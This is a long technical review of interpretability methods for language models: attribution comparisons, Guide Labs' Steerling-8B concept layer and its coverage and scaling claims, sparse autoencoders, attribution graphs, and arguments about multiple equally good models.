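These results are better evidence about the words than about how the models use them. A separate classifier judged the sentiment of the edited reviews, so a large change shows that the word carried sentiment, not that Gemma or Mistral relied on it. Deleting a word like "drug" can also make a request harmless, and a safe answer then doesn't show that the defence is better. For someone who only wants a safer or more neutral answer, the scores offer little advantage over asking another model which word to change.

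### Comparisons between methods

The most recent comparisons use left-to-right models, so they test ways of assigning scores but not the case for a trained mask. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. The paper's own method, also called DeltaTrace, runs the model on the real prompt and again with all the words under study replaced by the token that normally marks the end of a text. For each operation in the network, it divides the change in output between the two runs by the change in input. It then combines these slopes, working back from the output to the prompt. Where two quantities change together, it splits their joint effect equally. In the example with "shares" and "stocks", each word would again get 2.

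The main test deleted words in order of their scores and tracked how quickly the original response became less probable. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the 13 tasks. FlashTrace, an earlier method, did best on the other three, which required several separate facts at once. A perturbation method, which alters the input and observes the output, did worse than DeltaTrace on all 13. One weakness of DeltaTrace is that its stand-in is a prompt full of end-of-text tokens, and a model's training data probably contains few such prompts.

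*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also reports that its own method was the most faithful in tests of factual recall, reading comprehension and sentiment on Llama-3.1-8B. In each of these comparisons, developers tested their own method against others, and the tests differed between comparisons, so the results do not establish a general ranking.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that a common test of attribution methods can easily favor the wrong one. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, then measures how well this preserves the output. Methods that give every word a high score do better because they keep more words. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18, and the random scores got the better result,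 0.132 against 0.089.

Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. Random scores then did worse than the rest, but no method was clearly best. On both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, seven of the eight methods came within 0.02 of one another. When they instead removed the high-scoring words, several established methods did no better than random scores. Their test replaces words with zero vectors, so unfamiliar inputs may explain some of this.

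Even in the test that keeps high-scoring words, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words remained. Huang and Chan suggest that the models may need most of the context to do the task at all, or that the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order.

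## Splitting a prediction among built-in concepts

Identifying the prompt words that influenced an answer does not show why they mattered. In the savings question, "stock" could matter because it brings up risk or because it brings up share prices. Steerling-8B's concept layer separates these possibilities by splitting every logit into contributions from individual concepts.

### Earlier designs

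In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced the *concept bottleneck model*, a classifier that scores a set of named concepts and then predicts its answer from those scores alone. A bird classifier might score "red wings" and "hooked beak" and then predict the species from a weighted sum of the scores. Developers need training data labeled with the concepts as well as the species, but a user who notices a wrong concept score can correct it and see how the answer changes.

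A language model needs more information than any list of named concepts can hold. Guide Labs credits Ismail and colleagues with solving this problem for generative models in 2024 by adding a second group of variables, without labels, to hold whatever the named concepts miss. In 2025, Sun and colleagues built concept bottleneck versions of large language models, but they used small sets of concepts defined with ChatGPT for particular datasets. For news articles, the concepts were categories such as world, sport and business. Guide Labs considers such sets too narrow for training on general text.

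Other designs build in parts without naming them, so people have to work out after training what each part stands for. Backpack language models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, store several *sense vectors* for each token and predict from a weighted sum of them. TopK language models set all but the few largest values at chosen layers to zero, so that each hidden state consists of a few active features. PRISM, from 2026, predicts from a small mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples.

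### The layer step by step

For each position in a text, Steerling-8B computes a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. The concept layer that Guide Labs placed before the output head then works in five steps:

1. Two small networks read h. One gives each of the 33,732 known concepts an *activation* between 0 and 1, and the other does the same for the 101,196 unknown concepts.
2. The layer keeps the 32 highest known activations and the 128 highest unknown ones, and sets the others to zero.
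3. It multiplies each remaining activation by that concept's direction, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. Adding up the results gives a known part and an unknown part.
4. It subtracts both parts from h. Whatever is left is the remainder.
5. It adds the three parts together and passes the sum to the output head.

With k_i and K_i for the activation and direction of known concept i, and u_j and U_j for those of unknown concept j:

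known part = Σ k_i K_i

unknown part = Σ u_j U_j

remainder = h − known part − unknown part

The output head only multiplies and adds, so the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

logit of y = (known part · W_y) + (unknown part · W_y) + (remainder · W_y)

Each known concept contributes its activation times the dot product of its direction and the token's row, or k_i × (K_i · W_y). The table shows this for the token "risk", with invented numbers.

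| Source | Activation | Direction · row | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "Risk and Danger" | 0.8 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| Known concept "Second-Person Address" | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| An unknown concept | 0.6 | 2.0 | +1.2 |
| Remainder | – | – | +0.3 |
| Logit of "risk" | | | 3.0 |

In the second training stage, Guide Labs set a limit of 32 known and 128 unknown concepts per token, so a reader never has to consider more than 160 at once. The remainder absorbs the excluded concepts' share of the hidden state.

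Over a whole passage, the list can be much longer than 160, because different tokens can have different active concepts. A concept's score for the passage is the sum of its contributions to the tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens the concept affected. A concept gets a score of 2 whether it adds 0.02 to each of 100 tokens or 2 to a single token. If it adds 2 to one token and subtracts 2 from another, its score is zero.

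### Measuring coverage

Guide Labs' measure of coverage compares the sizes of the three parts and ignores their signs:

coverage = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |remainder|)

In the example, the known concepts contribute 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the logit of 3.0, the unknown concept contributes 1.2, and the remainder contributes 0.3. Coverage is therefore (1.5 + 1.2) / 3.0 = 0.90, but only half of the logit comes from concepts that were named in advance.

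### What an exact sum leaves open

Guide Labs describes the split as exact, which is true by definition because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. If the company replaced all of its roughly 135,000 concept directions with random ones, the remainder would change to match and the sum would still be exact.

The fifth step also undoes the fourth, because adding the known and unknown parts back to the remainder gives h again, as Guide Labs notes in an appendix. In normal use, the output head therefore receives the hidden state that the earlier layers computed, and deleting the concept layer would not change the text. The layer makes a difference during training and when someone changes an activation while keeping the remainder fixed.

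This design is less restrictive than the one Guide Labs described in December 2025, which sent only the known and unknown parts to the output head. The company said it had cut the direct path from the hidden state to the logits in that version, but the remainder restores it.

Coverage can also be high even when a prediction depends on the remainder. If the known concepts contribute +4 to a logit, the unknown concepts −4 and the remainder +1, coverage is 8/9, or 0.89. But the concepts' contributions cancel out, so the logit of 1 equals the remainder's contribution.

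A second problem is that only differences between logits affect probabilities. If a concept adds 2 points to every token in the vocabulary, no probability changes, but coverage still counts the 2 points. The same thing can happen with just two competing tokens:

| Token | Known | Unknown | Remainder | Logit | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.90 |
| stock | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 0.79 |

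Here "risk" leads by one point, and the whole lead comes from the remainder. An analyst can avoid this mistake by splitting one token's lead over another instead of splitting a single logit. The known and unknown concepts would then each score 0, and the remainder would score 1.

### Training the concepts to carry meaning

Since the equation holds for any set of directions, the concepts get their meaning from training. Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the *loss*, and Guide Labs adds together four losses with equal weights:

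total loss = prediction loss + concept loss + reconstruction loss + independence loss

The prediction loss is the usual one for a masked diffusion model. It is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that was masked.

The concept loss compares the known activations with labels that Guide Labs' annotation system had assigned to the training text. Each label applies to a *chunk*, a stretch of text that is usually about 150 tokens long on web pages, and does not say which tokens express the concept. The loss therefore combines the activations at the masked tokens into one probability that the concept appears at least once:

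probability for the chunk = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three masked tokens, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the chunk is labelled as containing the concept, training pushes this probability towards 1. One strong activation can raise it, but so can many weak ones, since 70 tokens with activations of 0.01 give a probability of about 0.5. The labels alone therefore don't ensure that the model learns where in a chunk a concept occurs.

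The loss also treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent, although Guide Labs said in December that a missing label means "unknown". The formula pushes down the activation of every concept without a label, including any that the annotation system overlooked.

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is less impressive than it looks, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, almost all of which are absent from any given chunk. For a chunk with 12 labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 12 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.003. Guide Labs reported a more informative figure in the release announcement, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text. This means that a text with a given concept gets a higher score than a text without it about 96% of the time.

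The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what remains of the hidden state h after the known part is removed. Guide Labs builds the known part from the true labels and subtracts it from h. The loss is the squared difference between the remainder and the unknown part. The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating information in the known ones.

The reconstruction and independence losses update only the network for the unknown concepts, so they do not train the rest of the model to produce hidden states that are easier to divide into concepts. The unknown concepts resemble a sparse autoencoder in this respect, except that Guide Labs trains them together with the model instead of afterwards.

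A forum poster discussing Guide Labs' release made a similar comparison, calling the model basically a diffusion model with a sparse autoencoder before the output head. The poster also objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no effect on its output. The exact sum does not rule this out, because it would hold even for concepts with no useful meaning. Answering the objection requires changing a concept and measuring how the text changes.

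### Switching from true labels to predictions

Early in training, the model's predicted activations are unreliable. They can also cause leakage. If the output head always received them, the prediction loss could train them to carry any information that helps predict the next word, whether or not it fits the label.

To limit both problems, Guide Labs replaced the predicted known part with one built from the true labels, a technique called *teacher forcing*. It did this every time at the start of training and half the time by the middle of the first stage, then reduced the rate to zero during the second stage. The finished model has to rely on its own predictions because new text has no labels.

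The unknown concepts have no true labels, so Guide Labs replaced the unknown part with the gap it was supposed to fill. The replacement rate fell from 100% to 50% over the first stage and was zero in the second.

A test on models with about 1.5 billion parameters supports keeping the true labels for a long time. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well each concept's name matched the tokens it favoured. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when Guide Labs kept the replacement rate at 50%, but stalled near 2.6 when the rate fell to zero early. The two models predicted text equally well. In Steerling-8B, the rating held steady at 3.77 after the second stage, so withdrawing the labels late in training did no visible harm.

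The true labels apply to a whole chunk, so the known part built from them is presumably the same at every position in that chunk. It can favour financial vocabulary throughout a passage about investing, but it can't help predict whether the next word is "risk" or "the".

Guide Labs also discouraged the model from relying on the remainder, by setting a random 10% of the values in it to zero during the first stage of training and 30% during the second.

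### How much the concepts carry

Coverage in Steerling-8B was as low as 0.62 early in the first stage, then rose towards the finished base model's 0.876. Guide Labs gives no separate figures for known and unknown concepts.

Guide Labs accepted somewhat lower coverage to save memory. A full table of directions for the unknown concepts would hold about 415 million numbers. The company replaced it with two smaller tables that together hold about 27 million and are multiplied to produce the directions. The unknown part can therefore vary in only 256 independent ways, while the hidden state has 4,096 numbers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter test, the smaller tables reduced coverage from about 0.90 to 0.80 with no loss of performance. Using five unknown concepts for each known one, instead of three, brought no measurable gain.

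Leaving out the remainder would have made coverage perfect, but Guide Labs kept it because a small model trained without it was clearly worse at predicting text from the start of training and never caught up. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage from four options, the small model's accuracy was about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so leaving out the remainder removed almost half of the model's advantage over chance.

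The February announcement is more favourable. Guide Labs reported that removing the remainder from Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, and took this as a sign that the model's predictions mostly go through concepts. The other test used a much smaller model trained without a remainder, whereas Guide Labs removed Steerling-8B's remainder after training. But multiple-choice tasks only require the model to rank a few given answers, which it may still do well after a change that would damage its writing. The test also left the unknown concepts in place, so it doesn't show how well the model would do with named concepts alone.

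### The cost in performance

In December, Guide Labs called interpretability a "fixed tax", meaning a small loss in performance that does not grow with the model. The company had trained left-to-right and diffusion models at three sizes, with and without the concept layer. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same for both versions at every size, and the gap was smallest for the larger models.

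The technical report tests this claim with more models. Guide Labs chose four computing budgets for each kind of model and trained four to six model sizes at each budget. It then estimated the lowest loss that each budget could achieve and fitted a curve to the results:

lowest loss = a × (computing budget)^b

If the concept layer raised the loss by the same proportion at every scale, models with and without it would have the same b but a different a. Guide Labs found different values of b, so the proportion changes with scale. The table converts each b into the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in computing. It also shows an estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data.

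| Model | Reduction per tenfold computing | Remaining loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

By these figures, models with the concept layer improve faster and eventually overtake the others. Guide Labs attributes the faster improvement to a penalty that the layer imposes on the smallest models, which shrinks as models grow and makes the curve look steeper, so it does not conclude that the layer is better. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the curves do not measure a fixed penalty. The intervals for the remaining loss are also too wide to support predictions about very large models.

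Estimates of the best model size are also unsettled. For diffusion models with concepts, the June version of Guide Labs' report gives an exponent of 0.503, so ten times as much computing would call for a model about 3.2 times as large. An appendix to the August version gives 0.503 in a table but 0.686 in the text, which would mean a model 4.9 times as large. Without concepts, the exponent is 0.632, so adding the concept layer lowers the exponent if 0.503 is right and raises it if 0.686 is right.

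The training budgets Guide Labs lists for its experiments run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, though it describes the range as three orders of magnitude. It trained models both with and without the concept layer only between 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about ten. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, hundreds of times more, and has no counterpart without the layer.

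Guide Labs checked whether it could predict Steerling-8B's loss from the small models. A formula that accounts for model size and data predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. Roughly speaking, the model gave the correct tokens 10% less probability than expected. A straight-line extrapolation did worse, predicting 2.25. This is a useful check on planning, but all the models it compares have the concept layer, so it can't show how much better an 8-billion-parameter model would be without one.

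### Does coverage improve with scale?

Guide Labs also reports that larger computing budgets make models more interpretable. Concept loss and coverage improved, as did its measures of how well concepts match their names and how separate the known and unknown parts are. However, the curves fit only moderately well, with the computing budget accounting for between 49% and 75% of the variation between models. A formula that used model size and the amount of data separately accounted for 62% to 94%.

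The two formulas disagree about where coverage is heading in diffusion models:

| Formula | Variation explained | Predicted coverage for Steerling-8B | Coverage at unlimited scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget only | 50% | 0.915 | 1.00 |
| Model size and data | 88% | 0.844 | 0.86 |

Steerling-8B's measured coverage of 0.876 is between the two predictions. The first formula implies that the part of the logit outside the concepts would eventually disappear as models grew. The second, which fits the small models much better, implies that coverage has already levelled off and that roughly an eighth of the logit would stay outside the concepts however large the model became. The measured value is slightly above the second formula's limit, but within its margin of error. The data therefore support the claim that coverage rose over the range tested, but not that it will keep rising.

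### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs compares Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. The average over the seven base-model benchmarks depends heavily on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the middle column gives the average without it. The last column gives the average on six benchmarks after each developer had tuned its model to follow instructions.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Without GSM8K | Tuned model, six tests |
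|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 52.9% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 54.0% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 54.6% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 61.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 62.8% | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 60.4% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek disappears when GSM8K, a set of math problems, is excluded. Steerling-8B solved 44% of those problems, compared with 13% for LLaMA2 and 17% for DeepSeek. That advantage probably comes from its training data, because its score rose from 14% to 44% in the second stage of training, which added more mathematics.

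Guide Labs says the base model is within about 10% of the other models on average, which is close to correct, since their mean is 57.8%. The gap is larger after tuning, when Steerling-8B scores 33.6% and the other five average 45.4%. LLaDA is the most similar in design, as it is also a masked diffusion model and Guide Labs borrowed much of its tuning method. LLaDA scores 10 points higher than Steerling-8B as a base model and 21 points higher after tuning.

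Ordinary training decisions can also change these scores substantially. During the first stage, Guide Labs gradually masked more of the text, and Steerling-8B lost about a quarter of its peak score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A more even masking schedule and better data in the second stage then raised the score by 17 points. Similar decisions may explain some of the gap between Steerling-8B and other models, and some of it is due to the other models being trained with more computing power.

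### Is the cost small and fixed?

The concept layer plausibly reduces performance only slightly in the range that Guide Labs tested, and the paired models from December are the best evidence for this. By the company's own formula, the layer accounts for only about 3% of the computing used to train Steerling-8B. It is not yet known whether the performance loss stays fixed. The most direct test would be to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept layer.

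The loss in performance also depends on how strictly the layer constrains the model. A layer with a remainder can pass on the hidden state unchanged, so it is not surprising that performance suffers little. Without a remainder, every prediction has to go through the concepts, and the small test model became much worse. That result is hard to reconcile with the December experiments, since the post describes a layer without a remainder and reports almost no loss of accuracy. The later compression of the unknown concepts may partly explain the difference, because it left them less able to replace the remainder. The evidence that the released design reduces performance only slightly comes from a layer that the model can partly bypass.

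The layer's share of the model will shrink with scale only if the number of concepts stays the same, but Guide Labs wants to expand to millions of concepts. Each known concept in Steerling-8B needs 4,096 parameters to detect it and another 4,096 for its direction, so a million of them would take about 8.2 billion parameters, more than the entire current model. To avoid that, Guide Labs would probably have to compress the known concepts as it did the unknown ones, and it has not yet tested how this would affect their meaning.

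## Finding concepts in a model trained without them

To find concepts in an ordinary language model, researchers usually train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the model's hidden states, leaving the model unchanged.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, reads a hidden state h and gives each of many thousands of *features* an activation of zero or more. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation z_j by that feature's direction d_j and adds up the results to rebuild h. Leaving out a constant term, the classic version minimises this loss:

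loss = |h − Σ z_j d_j|² + λ Σ z_j

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the highest activations, as Steerling-8B does. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on hidden states of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 features active per token.

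Nothing in this loss refers to human ideas. Researchers hope that a language model stores each concept as a direction, stores many more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, and uses only a few at a time. If so, rebuilding each hidden state from a few directions might recover the concepts.

The penalty can also distort the features. Suppose (1, 0) stands for investing and (0, 1) for risk, and risk comes up only in texts about investing. Rebuilding the hidden state (2, 1) from these two features takes activations of 2 and 1, for a total of 3. A single blended feature pointing along (2, 1) needs an activation of only 2.24, because every direction has length 1. With λ = 0.1, blending lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.22 and adds no reconstruction error. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by learning "risky investing" and switching "investing" off whenever the blend is active.

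*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a general rule that, for any two features in an optimal autoencoder, each is sometimes active without the other. If an "investing" feature stays off in some texts about investing, the cause may therefore be the autoencoder's loss rather than the language model.

### Naming features and measuring their effects

The features come without names, so Korznikov and colleagues labelled them with a common method. A language model reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description. A second model is given only the description and 100 new texts, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The score is the second model's accuracy.

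Random texts make this test easy. The descriptions "finance" and "falling share prices" would both distinguish texts that activate a feature about market crashes from texts about cooking, so EleutherAI, a research organisation, also tests descriptions on texts that activate similar features. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out that the score has another weakness because it mixes the quality of the description with that of the feature.

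To measure a feature's effect on a logit, an analyst subtracts z_j d_j from the hidden state and runs the remaining layers again. A cheaper estimate uses the gradient of the logit with respect to the hidden state:

estimated effect = z_j × (d_j · gradient)

If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.4, the estimate is 0.8. But removing the feature might lower the logit by only 0.5, because the later layers are nonlinear.

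The analyst also has to keep the reconstruction error in the hidden state, or the result will include the effect of the autoencoder's mistakes. With the error included, an autoencoder trained on the last hidden state would let the analyst write each logit as an exact sum, as Steerling-8B's concept layer does, so an exact sum is not an advantage of building concepts into a model.

### Building an attribution graph

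Features at one layer show what the model represents there, but not how the model computed them. An *attribution graph* links prompt tokens to features, those features to later ones, and the later features to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. A *transcoder* learns to produce the feed-forward part's output from its input using a few active features, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs its own input. Researchers can therefore replace the feed-forward part with a transcoder and trace how features affect one another.

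1. **Train the transcoders.** In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. The largest sets had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.
2. **Build a replacement model for one prompt.** The transcoders replace the feed-forward parts. The researchers add back whatever the transcoders got wrong, as *error nodes*, and hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their original values. On this prompt, the replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original.
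3. **Compute the links.** A link's strength is the activation of the source feature times the weight connecting it to the target. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming links. Error nodes have no incoming links, so the trace stops there.
4. **Prune the graph.** The researchers ignore the signs of the links and rescale each node's incoming links to add up to 1. They multiply the links along each path to the output and add up the paths to get each node's influence. They then remove nodes and links with little influence.
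5. **Intervene on the original model.** The researchers suppress or strengthen features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Other paths, which include a feature for sums near 92, estimate the size of the answer. Together, the paths activate a feature for sums ending in 95, and the model writes "95".

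To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of some activations. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98, which looks as if it had added 9 to itself. But reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, when adding 6 to itself would suggest 92. The test is better evidence that the two paths are separate than it is for any exact account of the arithmetic.

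### How much the graphs explain

The largest replacement for the 18-layer model, run without error nodes or frozen attention, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

Error nodes ensure that the output always matches, so a more useful test is how much of the graph consists of errors. In one representative graph, 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence, came from features or prompt tokens. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt, because a single error node on a path breaks the trace. Pruning reduces coverage further. For another prompt, the first measure was 87% for a graph with 236 nodes and 70% for one with 55 nodes, the default setting.

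Guide Labs says that autoencoders fail the agreement condition because rebuilding a hidden state does not establish what a feature does. The graphs partly meet it. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good one layer later and much worse many layers later. The checks in the case studies are coarse because the researchers usually changed groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

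Freezing attention leaves a larger gap in the graphs. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph links the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to the earlier one. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features. Error nodes can also hide almost all of a computation. When a prompt used scrambled spelling to request malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not trace the model's refusal.

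In 2026, researchers applied the graphs to new questions and tried to reduce the manual work. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the graphs to study whether models plan rhyming words in advance. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the differences between a reasoning model and the model it was trained from, for example when the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes the nodes automatically. It uses the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so no features have to be trained. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons worked clearly worse than transcoders, so it is not settled which makes the better graph.

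### Features that change with the random seed

The features an autoencoder learns depend on the random numbers it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets these numbers. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other autoencoder. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a larger autoencoder. Many unshared features had good descriptions, so each run had missed some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up hidden states, not a complete list of what the model uses.

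Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and about 10% in at most 5%. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8%.

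Although the individual directions of the unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same region of the hidden state each time, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, any position on a map can be described using north and east or using north-east and north-west. This supports using the autoencoder to describe the region as a whole, but not relying on the name of one unstable feature. These autoencoders were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who found less overlap as size increased, so the 75% may not hold for larger ones.

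### Random baselines

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random parameters. The features got about the same automatic labelling scores as features from trained models, so a good score does not show that a feature reflects anything the language model learned. Stability across seeds does distinguish trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their test on a GPT-2 with random parameters, most of the stable features disappeared.

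Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial hidden states, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, each of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct hidden states well and still miss most of the directions they were built from.

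They then trained autoencoders on real hidden states while restricting some parts to random values. The table gives results for the middle of Gemma-2-2B. The detection test measures how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as a text's topic, and guessing scores 0.50. The editing test measures whether one fact, such as the country Paris is in, can be changed without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

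| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In this work, random autoencoders match trained ones at detection and editing only if the best restricted version is chosen separately for each test. Guide Labs cites the result without this condition. Fixed random directions nearly match trained autoencoders at detection but not at editing. Their editing score also overstates how well they edit, because it averages success at changing the fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Across two models and several layers, the fully trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons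 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

The version that matches at editing is not really random, because its restriction leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions with this many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A stricter limit of 0.95 still allows a cosine of 0.31, and it lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

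The results are stronger evidence against the tests than against autoencoders, and Korznikov and colleagues present them that way. Chanin (2026) similarly found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two other measures in the standard test suite were unfit for use and the rest were noisier than researchers had assumed.

Trained features do better than random directions in some tests. *SAE-Audit* (2026) looked for single features that detect attributes of clinical trials, choosing each feature on half of the trials and testing it on the other half. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.40 for autoencoder features, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. But when many features were used together to predict whether a trial would be completed, the autoencoder's lead over random directions was only 1.8 percentage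 points (interval −1.2 to 4.9). Training seems to help more with finding features that people can name than with extracting information.

### The argument from many equally good models

Guide Labs has another argument for building concepts in, which would apply even if autoencoders worked perfectly:

1. Many models predict equally well but work differently inside.
2. An explanation made after training describes only one of them.
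3. Since another training run could have produced a different model, the explanation is arbitrary.

The company's remedy is to fix the concepts before training, so that every run uses the same ones.

The first premise is well supported. Statisticians call the group of nearly equally good models a *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as the set of all models whose loss is at most a small amount ε above that of the best model. Guide Labs cites 2022 work by Brunet and colleagues, in which models with almost the same accuracy gave the same input opposite effects.

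Suppose "shares" and "stocks" always appear together in the training texts. One model adds 4 to the logit of "risk" when the input contains "shares", and another adds 4 when it contains "stocks". The two models make identical predictions on those texts, but a faithful attribution credits "shares" in the first model and "stocks" in the second. If a user writes only "shares", the logit rises by 4 only in the first model. The attributions differ because the models respond to different words, and each attribution correctly predicts what its model will do with a new prompt.

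The conclusion therefore doesn't follow for an auditor. Someone investigating why a bank's model refused a loan needs an explanation of that model. The explanation can be right or wrong even if another training run might have produced a model that used different factors. The argument is stronger for a bank that retrains its model every month and wants to compare explanations over time.

A more serious problem for the auditor is that one model can have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found that many different ones passed the usual tests. It also considered the practical option of giving up on a unique explanation and requiring only that an explanation predict the model's behaviour or help people control it.

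In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the analyst's choices affect explanations of how GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John. The tool picks out a *circuit*, a set of connections that supposedly produces the behaviour. Mahale ran it with thousands of combinations of published settings and turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Pairs of combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement located the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. Some statements differed only in the size of the circuit, but even among circuits of equal size, the location differed in 27% of pairs. For random circuits of equal size, it differed in 38%, so the tool's results were not purely random. The study covers one small model and one task, and it did not test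 transcoder graphs.

Building concepts into a model helps analysts get consistent results. Two analysts who apply Guide Labs' formula to the same Steerling-8B output get the same concept scores, but if they each trained an autoencoder, they might not even get the same features. They could also agree by sharing one published autoencoder, though, and in either case their explanation could still be wrong.

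A fixed vocabulary also doesn't ensure that every training run learns the same computation. Guide Labs acknowledges that different runs still produce different parameters. In one run, "Risk and Danger" might contribute 2.0 to a logit of 3.0 and the unknown concepts 1.0, while in another the same concept might contribute 0.5 and the unknown concepts 2.5. The explanation would still depend on the run. Three-quarters of Steerling-8B's concepts are unknown. These have no fixed vocabulary and may vary with the random seed, as autoencoder features do.

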